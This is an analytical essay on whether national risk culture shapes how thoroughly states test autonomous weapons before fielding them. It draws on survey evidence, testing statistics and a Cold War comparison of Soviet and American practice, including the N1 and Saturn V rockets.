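# Cultural Differences in Pre-Deployment Testing and Races to Field Autonomous Weapons

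## What testing before deployment is, and how national caution could affect a race

Pre-deployment testing consists of the trials, simulations and reviews a weapon goes through before troops use it in operations. Armed forces test to find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and to learn what a weapon will do before lives depend on it. States differ in how much they test, and people often attribute the difference to national culture, saying that some countries are more willing to use a weapon that is not fully proven. This idea leads to a worry about arms races in autonomous weapons. A state that accepts more risk might field them early, and more cautious rivals might then cut their own tests to keep up.

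### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The American directive on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the same definition. Its full wording, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as the weapon can attack without further input.

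Governments took years to agree on anything similar. A United Nations expert group adopted a report with a working definition on 4 September 2026 (covered in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In a session before the adoption, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended (United Nations machine transcript).

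In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, describes a working example, the Israeli Harpy. Troops can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, build the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon picks the particular radar. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, has a mode that matches camera images against learned representations of target types, so the machine does more of the classifying. Testers have to check in advance whatever the machine does after launch, because there may be nobody to correct it then.

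### The stages of testing

In developmental testing, the developer or programme office looks for faults and checks that the weapon meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary users try the weapon in realistic conditions to learn whether it would work in combat. Armed forces do both because a drone can meet every specification in its contract and still be too difficult for a tired crew to operate in sleet.

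The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) has traditionally run developmental and operational testing in strict sequence. A weapon that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A weapon that passes both is ready for fielding, which means giving it to military units for operational use. According to the study, this sequence worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails when testers apply it to AI.

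Legal review is a separate stage, in which lawyers assess whether troops could use the weapon without breaking the laws of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to make this assessment for every new weapon. Turkey, which did not join, stated at the September 2026 session that each state conducts such reviews under its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Lawyers also need data from the engineers, because they cannot judge whether a weapon can distinguish a rocket launcher from a lorry without knowing how often it confuses the two.

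How much testing a state can sensibly leave undone before deployment depends partly on how well it monitors the weapon afterward. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends monitoring after fielding because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends using data logs, user reports, and "red teams" that try to make the fielded weapon fail. Monitoring also makes it harder to rank states by caution, because an army that fields a weapon early and monitors it closely may end up knowing more about it than an army that tests for years but does no monitoring after fielding.

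Formal approval can also miss many safety problems. The same guidebook describes a case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a program that learns from examples. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before the aircraft flew, a team of experts searched the planned flight tests for hazards. They found 50 additional safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

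### Why autonomy makes testing harder

In an ordinary aircraft, the pilot deals with unexpected situations. Without a pilot, the software has to handle every combination of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy action, so testers have to find out whether it can. The Department of Defense puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. At one test a second, a billion tests would take almost 32 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish in under two weeks, but the results would be reliable only if the simulations resembled war, and the department concedes that simulations often miss the complexity of real combat.

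Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a weapon's weak spots. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that "the adversary always gets a vote." Once an opponent finds a decoy or a jamming pattern that fools the weapon, a failure that was one in a million on the test range can become routine at the front. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but real opponents hide their equipment and tactics and put out false information about both.

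Most current AI models do not keep learning in the field, as the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) points out, but every software update can change performance significantly, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Systems that do learn in use would make this problem worse. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, a change that its users might barely notice until they needed it to cross brown ground.

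Learned behaviour is also hard to inspect. In machine learning, engineers show a model many examples, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes hundreds of millions of them, until the outputs are right. Because engineers do not write the rules themselves, they can learn little about what the model picked up by reading the code. A vision system that stops at stop signs might actually be responding to a certain shade of red.

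Test engineers have long tested systems at a few points and estimated their behaviour in between. This works for aircraft because their behaviour changes smoothly over most of their range, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as speeds near Mach 1. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that systems with learned components can behave unacceptably at scattered points throughout the range, with no theory to predict where. Engineers who estimate behaviour between test points will therefore tend to think the system more predictable than it is. The department advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for the worst case.

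### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon passes n trials without a single failure, and let p be its true failure rate per trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that for a given p the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Testers can then ask how high p could be before a clean run would have taken implausible luck. With the customary cut-off of 5%, they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

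p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

After 30 trials without a failure, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, and the shortcut gives 10%. After 300, the exact limit is 0.99%, and the shortcut gives 1%. Thirty clean trials therefore cannot rule out a weapon that fails nearly one time in ten. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000, and a single failure in 300 trials raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. These limits are the highest failure rates the trials have not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. If an army fires 10,000 weapons after 300 clean trials, about 100 of them could fail without contradicting the test results.

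All of this assumes that the trials are independent, which is usually too optimistic for software. Unlike thirty coin tosses, thirty runs of the same program on the same range, in the same weather, against the same target may give little more information than one, because a program that receives nearly the same inputs will mostly do the same thing. If an army runs 300 trials as 30 runs at each of ten sites, and the runs at any one site would all succeed or all fail together, it has only ten independent trials and the upper limit is 26%. In real cases the limit lies somewhere between 1% and 26%, and the number of trials alone is not enough to determine where.

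The formula also needs trials that resemble the missions to come. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, concluded that statistical sampling of missions will not work for autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will arise, even before accounting for an enemy's actions. Every copy of the weapon also carries the same software, so a flaw in a target-recognition program can appear across a whole fleet at once, whereas worn bearings fail one at a time.

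No practical number of trials will settle whether an autonomous weapon is safe to field, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is enough. National caution could affect that decision.

### Three claims in one

The popular account joins three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Nations differ in risk tolerance.
2. The difference shows in how much they test.
3. The difference changes how rivals behave.

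Risk tolerance is how large an expected loss from failure a decision-maker accepts for a given gain. It can differ between a country's public, its officials and the state, so a survey that finds citizens relaxed about risk may not reflect the views of the people who approve weapons. Engineering culture is more closely tied to testing. It consists of the habits and beliefs engineers share about how much evidence they need before releasing a system. Two countries could have similar public attitudes to risk but very different engineering cultures, or the reverse.

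Even a well-established difference in attitudes to risk would not show which country tests more. Officials who buy weapons face two kinds of risk, and reducing one can increase the other. Acquisition risk is the risk that a weapon bought quickly turns out late, costly or faulty. Operational risk is the risk that troops lose or die because they lack a weapon or have one that fails. A minister who dreads leaving soldiers without a weapon may field it early out of caution. Boldness can also lead to more testing. An engineer who is happy to crash prototypes learns more in a year than one who fears that a public failure will end the programme.

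Rivals seldom see each other's test records, but they do see weapons on parade or in battle. A rival would cut its own tests in response only if it believed that early fielding brings a real advantage and that skipping tests would save useful time. Formal models of races often include a version of the second belief, called the safety-performance trade-off, in which effort or time spent on safety lowers the chance of winning. A rival might equally conclude that a badly tested weapon poses little threat.

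If American officials believe the United States is about to lose to China, they could shorten tests even if Chinese engineers are just as careful as American ones. At the launch of a report on testing military AI, which Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, Shanahan warned that it would be risky for Americans to tell themselves they will lose to China unless they field AI as fast as possible.

### What else could explain a difference in testing

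If one state tests its drones half as much as another, the difference could be due to culture, institutions, money, being at war or being behind in the race. Comparing two countries can rarely separate these causes, because the countries usually differ in several of them at once, so changes within one country are more useful evidence.

Institutions are the laws, offices and chains of authority that make testing happen. The United States has the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing of US weapons. A country without such an office might test less even if its engineers were just as careful. Authority can be missing in the United States too. The National Academies found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the power to make the department-wide changes that testing AI required.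 Reforms can help show whether institutions or culture explain how a country tests. If testing changes soon after the rules do, with the same engineers in place, the rules were responsible, but if the old habits persist, culture looks more likely.

Researchers have to measure attitudes separately from the testing those attitudes are supposed to explain. Defenders of the cultural view can reply that culture produced the institutions, and it may have, but if every institution counts as culture, no observation could disprove their theory.

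A shortage of money is often a good explanation for limited testing. Test ranges, targets and expendable prototypes are expensive, and even in the United States, which has the world's largest defence budget, the National Academies described past testing as "notoriously under-resourced". If a shortage of funds is the cause, testing should grow when budgets do. There must be another reason when officials stop testing early despite having ample funds and idle ranges.

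War can make delaying deployment more dangerous. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense describes a case in which commanders want an autonomous system for a coming operation. Sending it now could save lives, but it has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already misbehaved several times. The department does not say whether to send it. Officials from a cautious country might well do so. If war causes the reduced testing, testing should shrink when the fighting starts and recover when it ends, and countries with quite different traditions should test similarly during war. A gap that persists between two states in equally desperate wars would be evidence that culture matters.

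A state that is behind in a technology has more to gain from haste than the leader does, whatever its people think about risk. Comparing how one state tests different technologies can help separate this effect from culture. If the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tested at length where China leads and briefly where it trails, China's position would explain the pattern better than national character would. A cultural habit should appear in both cases and persist if the leader and follower traded positions.

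## Surveys of risk attitudes and engineering practice across countries

Researchers have mostly measured national attitudes to risk with surveys, and how countries rank depends heavily on the questions asked.

### Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index

The best-known measure is the uncertainty avoidance index, which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede designed to capture how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity and the unknown. Hofstede surveyed IBM employees in dozens of countries and, as EBSCO's *Uncertainty avoidance* recounts, built national profiles for forty of them that include the index.

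*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) lists the four questions behind the index: how often the respondent feels nervous or tense, how healthy the respondent is, whether someone can manage well without a precise answer to every question a subordinate asks, and whether employees should follow company rules even when breaking one would help the company. None involves a gamble or a choice between speed and safety. The question about rules is the closest to weapons testing. An engineer who never breaks rules will not skip a required test but may never run one that nobody requires.

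Wikiversity's *Uncertainty avoidance* (2022) gives scores of 95 for Russia, 92 for Japan, 85 for South Korea, 81 for Israel, 65 for Germany, 46 for the United States, 40 for India, 35 for Britain and 30 for China. A table from AFS-USA, a student exchange organisation, gives the same figures for Germany, Britain, India, Israel and the United States, and puts France at 86. If these scores ranked countries by military caution, we would expect Russia to test far more than the United States, China to test less, and Israel, which built the Harpy, to be one of the more careful countries.

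That reading of the index has two problems. Hofstede himself insisted that avoiding uncertainty differs from avoiding risk, and a person who hates uncertainty may do something rash to end it. The sample also consisted of IBM employees, who did not represent their countries, and the people an American computer firm hired may have differed from their compatriots in different ways in Peru than in France. Sampling one employer does, however, keep occupation and company rules roughly constant, and IBM staff probably resemble weapons engineers more than the general public does.

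Hofstede's 1983 plot of about fifty countries and regions, reproduced in the University of Cincinnati's *Uncertainty Avoidance and Masculinity*, includes neither China nor the Soviet Union, which is a more damaging problem for anyone interested in great-power rivalry. Their scores must come from later work. Scores from culturally similar places cannot fill the gap, because Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan all have mostly ethnic Chinese populations but score 8, 29 and 69 in the AFS-USA table.

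Researchers also disagree about what uncertainty avoidance means. GLOBE, a rival project on national cultures, defines it as how far a society relies, and should rely, on norms, rules and procedures to make the future more predictable. It asks, for example, whether people in a society stress order and consistency even at the expense of experimentation. A country of anxious people with few procedures could score high on Hofstede's index and low on GLOBE's. GLOBE's definition looks more useful for explaining test regimes, but a society's reliance on rules and procedures is close to the thing being explained.

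### The Global Preference Survey

Economists prefer to ask about choices. Falk and colleagues designed the Global Preference Survey, which covered about 80,000 people as part of Gallup's 2012 World Poll, in 76 countries with roughly 90% of the world's population. The samples are nationally representative, with a median of 1,000 people per country and larger numbers in China (2,574), India (2,539) and Russia (1,498). To choose the questions, the team ran experiments with real rewards and kept the questions that best predicted behavior in them. They then tested the questions in 22 countries and scaled the sums of money to each country's median household income.

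The risk measure has two parts. In the first, respondents choose between a sure payment and a draw with equal chances of a fixed prize and nothing. The interviewer raises the sure payment in the next question if they take the draw and lowers it if they take the sure payment. Five such choices give an estimate of the sure payment that the respondent values as much as the draw. In the second part, respondents rate their general willingness to take risks on an 11-point scale. Falk and colleagues combined the parts with weights of 47% and 53%, then rescaled the result so that the average across all individuals is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.

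Average risk tolerance differed significantly at the 1% level in 78% of all possible pairs of countries. The average was 0.34 for sub-Saharan Africa, 0.15 for the group made up of the United States, Canada and Australia, −0.10 for South and East Asia, and −0.11 for Western Europe. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East.

But differences between countries are small compared with differences between people in the same country. Only 9.0% of the variation in risk-taking is between countries. Some of the rest is noise, because people do not always give the same answer when asked twice. Correcting for this noise would raise the between-country share to about 15–18%, assuming the usual consistency of such answers, or to 27% under a very pessimistic assumption about consistency.

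A short calculation shows how little an average says about a person. Suppose the averages of two populations differ by d, and individuals within each follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The chance that a random person from the more risk-tolerant population is the bolder of a random pair is

P = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap between the American-Canadian-Australian group and South and East Asia is 0.25, and s is about 0.95, which gives P = 57%. A coin toss would give 50%. Removing the noise in people's answers raises the figure only to about 60%. Even a gap of one full standard deviation, the sort that separates countries near opposite ends of the ranking, gives 77%.

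The survey also provides a check on Hofstede's index. Across 62 countries, uncertainty avoidance and willingness to take risks had a correlation of −0.38, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relation. That the two measures are related at all is a little surprising, since Hofstede's index uses questions about nerves and health. They differ on China. Hofstede's index rates the Chinese as more comfortable with uncertainty than almost anyone else, while Falk and colleagues found China, Japan and South Korea consistently risk averse, so a respectable survey can be cited to describe China as either bold or cautious.

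### Public support for autonomous weapons

General attitudes to risk might matter less than attitudes to the weapons themselves. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* reports a 2018 Ipsos poll of 18,795 people, of whom 22% supported the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 61% opposed it. Support was highest in India, where 50% were in favor and 37% opposed, while Israelis split evenly at 41% each.

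Opponents outnumbered supporters by 28 percentage points in both China and the United States. Support was higher in China (32%, compared with 24%), but so was opposition (60%, compared with 52%). The main difference was that fewer Chinese respondents were undecided. Hofstede's scores would not have predicted much of this, since Israel and India are far apart on his index but were the two most favourable publics in the poll.

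A survey question about support also combines people's different reasons for it. Somebody may back a weapon because they tolerate its errors, because they think it makes few, or because they expect an enemy to have it. Experiments can separate these reasons by changing what respondents read. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested three possible objections on 999 Americans: accidents, unclear responsibility when something goes wrong, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators.

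The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann then ran an experiment, titled *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but people in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference.

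This is one of the most useful survey results on national risk tolerance. If the Chinese public cared less about malfunctions, a warning about them should have reduced support for the weapons less in China than elsewhere. The similar reactions suggest that the higher Chinese support comes from something else, such as trust in the army or optimism about technology. However, the finding concerns hypothetical weapons, and reactions described as "similar" could still differ modestly between countries.

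A larger survey found a similar pattern. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Differences between countries were moderate.

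Optimism about AI in general was the strongest predictor of support for its military use, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, as one would expect if rivalry mattered. So were people who saw more dangers in AI. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the reverse, and suggest that some respondents see the dangers as a reason to have the weapons. Public worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to how much testing people would demand.

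Country averages from this survey should be compared with care, because some populations use the top of a rating scale more freely than others. A valid comparison requires that people with the same attitude give the same answers in every country, and the data met this requirement only after the researchers split the six uses into lethal and non-lethal groups. The sample also excludes Russia, Israel, India, Turkey and Ukraine, several of which matter more to the subject than Finland or Spain.

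### Trust in automation among the public and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people let a machine change their minds, which is closer to behaviour than what people say in opinion surveys they would accept. They studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is good.

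About 9,000 adults took part, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

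Participants changed their answer 23% of the time when they had the chance. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was highest, at 25%, among beginners with a little knowledge of AI, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most.

Being told that an algorithm had been tested extensively raised people's chance of switching by only 1.7 percentage points, with other factors held constant. The information mattered more to people who trusted AI more, and those with a low opinion of AI largely ignored it. If the general public set the standard for weapons, a long test programme would gain a developer very little extra confidence.

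Horowitz and Kahn's experiment covered nine countries but did not rank them, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. They gave each country its own constant in their statistical model so that national differences would not distort the other estimates. Their published results concern knowledge, trust and testing, not comparisons between countries, such as whether Russians are more credulous than Swedes.

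Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the earlier experiment's task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from that experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds in which an algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of those rounds and civilians in 9.0%.

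Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%.

Cadets also paid attention to testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was unfinished, whereas the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). West Point teaches its students about AI and when to trust it, so training is a plausible cause.

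The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all American, while the civilians came from nine countries. The surveys took place three years apart, and only 45% of the cadets invited completed theirs. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. Still, the study is a warning against using a public survey to predict what soldiers will do. It is weaker evidence about colonels and test directors, because nobody has run the same exercise with them in several countries.

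### Software projects in four regions

Engineering practice is better evidence of engineering culture than public opinion is. *A Global Survey of Software Development Practices* (Cusumano, MacCormack and colleagues, 2003) is the most direct international comparison, covering 104 completed projects from 2001–2002. The projects came from firms such as Infosys and Tata in India, Hitachi and NEC in Japan, Siemens and Nokia in Europe, and Microsoft and IBM in the United States. Two American defence contractors, Lockheed Martin and TRW, also took part, but most of the software was for business customers.

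Respondents reported which practices their project had used and how many defects customers found in the first 12 months. The practices included regression tests, in which engineers rerun old tests on each new version to check that they have not broken anything that used to work.

| | India | Japan | United States | Europe and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 24 | 27 | 31 | 22 |
| Detailed designs before coding | 100% | 85% | 32% | 68% |
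| Design reviews | 100% | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| Code reviews | 96% | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| Testers paired with developers | 54% | 44% | 35% | 32% |
| Early trial release to customers | 67% | 67% | 77% | 82% |
| Regression tests on every version | 92% | 96% | 71% | 77% |
| Median defects per 1,000 lines of code | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Projects requiring high reliability | 33% | 44% | 26% | 18% |

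These results appear at first to support the cultural account. American teams wrote fewer designs, held fewer reviews and ran fewer regression tests than Japanese teams, and their customers found six times as many defects per line of code. The gap in regression testing, 22 of 31 American projects against 26 of 27 Japanese ones, is also hard to attribute to chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap this wide would arise about 1.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test), although a survey covering a dozen practices in four regions has many chances to produce one such gap.

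India does not fit the pattern. Indian teams were at least as formal as Japanese ones on almost every measure of design and review, yet their median defect rate was slightly worse than the American one. Hofstede's index does not explain this formality, since India scores 40, close to the United States at 46 and far below Japan at 92. A commercial explanation fits better. Indian firms were competing for foreign contracts, and observers at the time thought that they adopted formal methods partly to signal quality to distant clients, who could inspect a certificate more easily than the code.

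The Japanese defect rate also has rival explanations. Japan had the largest share of projects that needed high reliability, and the largest share running on mainframes, the big central computers of banks and large companies. In any country, a team building a payments system will test more than one building an office tool. Measuring defects per line of code also favours wordier programs, because the same number of faults gives a higher rate in a shorter program. Cusumano and colleagues note that Americans tended to write shorter programs and spend time optimising them. The survey did not match projects by type or size, and the paper describes its comparisons as informal, without statistical analysis.

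Selection bias may be the biggest problem. Cusumano and colleagues emailed industry specialists and researchers around the world and asked them to pass the invitation on. Taking part required detailed project records, so well-run projects were more likely to be included. If teams from badly run projects responded more often in the United States than in Japan, the gap between the countries would come partly from who responded.

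Two earlier studies do not settle the matter. In 1990 Cusumano and Kemerer compared 40 American and Japanese projects and found fewer defects in the Japanese ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 1996 Blackburn, Scudder and Van Wassenhove surveyed 40 projects from the United States and Japan and 98 from Western Europe, mainly to learn what made development faster. No later survey seems to have repeated the four-region comparison with matched projects or a random sample, so the best direct evidence on national engineering practice is more than twenty years old and concerns business software.

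The pilot for the 2003 survey, which covered about 30 projects at Hewlett-Packard and its offshoot Agilent, is in some ways more informative because it compares teams with a common corporate background. Design reviews and regression tests on each version were associated with fewer defects. Projects that gave customers early prototypes and trial versions had fewer defects and produced more code per programmer. These are correlations, and good teams may do everything well, but they are evidence against the idea that all time spent on testing is lost.

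### From a national average to a decision to field a weapon

None of these surveys sampled the ministers, generals, programme managers or test engineers who approve weapons. Public opinion may constrain these people, but Jungherr and colleagues did not observe how officials turn attitudes into policy. A voter who opposes autonomous weapons is also unlikely to know how many test flights a particular weapon has had.

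If, however, officials were a random sample of their compatriots, figures from the Global Preference Survey could be used to compare a five-person approval board from the American-Canadian-Australian group with one from South and East Asia. The board from the less risk-tolerant region would be the bolder of the two about a third of the time. With boards of 100 people, this would happen only about 3% of the time, because individual differences would largely cancel out. Defenders of the cultural view can fairly argue that national averages should therefore matter in weapons programmes, which employ thousands of people, but the average gap would still be only a quarter of a standard deviation.

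Officials are not a random sample of the population, and selection could easily outweigh a gap of that size. Falk and colleagues found that women were on average 0.17 standard deviations less willing to take risks than men, and that willingness fell with age. A change in the sex ratio or average age of an approval board could therefore offset much of the difference between regions. Military training and promotion would shift risk attitudes further, in directions no cross-national survey has measured.

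It is also unclear whether a general attitude to risk carries over into a specialised job. In the Global Preference Survey, people who scored higher on risk-taking than others in their country were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, and countries with higher average scores had more entrepreneurial activity. But these are mostly choices about one's own money and health. The worst outcome in the survey's draw is winning nothing, whereas an official who approves an unproven weapon puts other people's lives at risk and works under rules that someone else wrote. In one laboratory race experiment, measured risk preference did not predict who made unsafe choices. Falk and colleagues found that the frequency of armed conflict was strongly correlated with negative reciprocity, the willingness to take revenge and punish unfairness, which they measured separately from risk-taking.

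The cultural view is stronger if it rests on the rules and habits that engineers learn at work rather than on national temperament. Such habits clearly exist, and the software survey detected some of them, but they also spread between countries. Michael Cusumano, who led that survey, wrote in Computerworld's *'Made in India' a New Sign of Software Quality* that he had advised the American firm Motorola on software methods in 1990, using his book on Japanese software factories as a blueprint. Motorola's Indian subsidiary later became one of 11 software facilities in India, out of some two dozen in the world, to hold the top rating for disciplined development, and it was among the firms that supplied the survey's Indian data.

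## Soviet and American weapons testing in the Cold War

The Soviet Union and the United States spent more than forty years building the same kinds of weapons against each other. Their engineers worked under very different political and economic systems, so if engineering culture determines how much a state tests, the amount of testing should differ between the two countries.

### Tanks, fighters and troop trials

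Western analysts learned much of what they knew about Soviet design by taking weapons apart. In *The Process of Soviet Weapons Design* (1978), RAND Corporation economist Arthur Alexander described the same features in tanks, ships, aircraft and missiles: simple equipment, parts shared between weapons, small changes from one model to the next, and limited performance. He gave the example of an anti-aircraft vehicle, first seen in the mid-1960s, that had a light-tank chassis from the early 1950s, a version of a tank engine from the late 1930s, 1950s electronics and slightly modified guns from the Second World War.

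In September 1976, a Soviet pilot landed a MiG-25 interceptor in Japan, which gave analysts a chance to check the pattern. They found steel and aluminium where they might have expected titanium, electronics that mostly used vacuum tubes, and an ejection seat and cockpit instruments from older aircraft. The builders had left rivets unground wherever the airflow did not matter.

Soviet designers were cautious in reusing proven parts, since a part that has already served for twenty years leaves testers with less to find out. They took risks selectively. The T-62 tank, for example, had a smooth-bore gun long before other countries adopted one, but the gun was the only major part that differed from the previous tank. American engineers more often developed a weapon and its subsystems from scratch, which gave their testers more to do.

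Soviet weapons went through factory trials under the design bureau, then state trials under a commission in which the military customer had the leading role. Troops also tried many of them. The air force received 25 swept-wing and 25 delta-wing versions of the MiG-21 fighter, chose the delta, and sent early examples to regiments for further trials. Western observers saw a preliminary T-72 tank in exercises in 1970, and the army apparently tried several more versions over the next few years. Alexander called the evidence fragmentary but thought such trials were essential to the Soviet system because designers with limited technology had to choose carefully what to give up.

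American practice varied too. The US Air Force developed Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, using a method called concurrency, building launch sites and production lines while flight tests were still revealing faults. In 1974 it compared two prototype light fighters in flight tests before choosing the F-16, much as the Soviet air force had done with the MiG-21. The American services, like the Soviet military, largely judged their own weapons until Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983.

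Alexander attributed the differences between Soviet and American habits mostly to doctrine and economics. The Soviet Union planned to fight with mass conscript armies, which needed cheap weapons that were easy to operate. Central planners allocated materials long in advance, so a designer who asked for a new component might not get it. *Design to Price* (Alexander, 1973) traced the heavy regulation of American projects to scattered authority and a greater concern for equity than for efficiency. That concern is arguably cultural, but it has little to do with tolerating failure.

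The contrast is easy to overstate. Alexander drew the two countries' weapons as overlapping curves on a scale of novelty, but the curves were hypothetical, and he conceded that his hardware evidence reflected the technology of the mid-1960s at the latest. The persistence of the Soviet pattern also does not prove that culture sustained it. Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, found the pattern consistent with doctrine and the economy from the 1930s to the 1980s, so habits and institutions had half a century to reinforce each other.

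Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles were important exceptions to this pattern. Soviet engineers could learn from foreign work such as the German V-2 rocket, but they had no established domestic industry to build on. Political leaders pushed both through with special committees and priority funding. An autonomous weapon that depends on learned software is closer to these cases than to a new tank with an old engine.

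### Why nobody fired the N1's first stage on the ground

The Soviet N1 and the American Saturn V moon rockets make a good comparison because both came from missile engineers who faced the same problem at nearly the same time. Neither rocket was a weapon, although a 1962 Soviet review named defence as the N1's main purpose.

| | N1 | Saturn V |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage engines | 30 | 5 |
| Engine firings before flight | Two engines in each batch of six, as a sample | Every engine, at least three times |
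| Complete first stage fired on the ground | No | Yes |
| First flight | February 1969 | November 1967 |
| Result | 4 flights, all lost during the first-stage burn | 13 flights, none lost during launch, though the second had serious engine faults |

The most detailed inside account is Boris Chertok's memoir *Rockets and People*. Chertok was a deputy to Sergei Korolev, whose bureau designed both the N1 and the R-7, the first intercontinental missile. He writes that engineers in the American programme built test stands for single engines and for every full-sized stage, and tried to leave for flight tests only what they could not test on the ground. They fired each production engine twice before delivery and again as part of its stage.

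These repeated firings were acceptance tests, which look for faults in the particular engine that will fly, whereas design tests show whether an engine of that type can work. In January 1967 an explosion destroyed a Saturn third stage on a test stand in California because a manufacturer had used the wrong welding material on a helium tank. The same fault in flight could have caused a mission to fail.

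The N1's original engines could not be reused after a firing, so engineers test-fired two from each batch of six and flew the other four. If a batch contained one bad engine, there was a 4/6, or 67%, chance that it was not one of the two tested. This was more serious because the rocket had so many engines. If each engine works with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all n work is r^n. With r = 0.99, that is 95% for five engines but only 74% for thirty. For all thirty to work nine times out of ten, r must be at least 0.9965. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 850 firings without a failure to show that.

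The N1 was designed to fly even if some of its thirty engines failed. A control system could shut down a failing engine and the one opposite it. But this worked only if the failing engine didn't damage others, and in a tightly packed cluster one exploding engine can destroy its neighbours. Only firing the whole stage would have tested the cluster before launch.

Korolev's engineers had fired a complete R-7 on a stand at Zagorsk, near Moscow, but Leonid Voskresenskiy, a senior deputy in charge of testing, pointed out that the missile had still needed four attempts to get off the ground. A draft of the September 1962 decree on the N1 included a stand for firing the rocket's first stage, but someone crossed it out during negotiations, with Korolev's consent. Korolev hoped to avoid the expense by firing engines one at a time on existing stands. Voskresenskiy demanded stands for every stage, and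 Gleb Tabakov, the director of the Zagorsk test centre, supported him.

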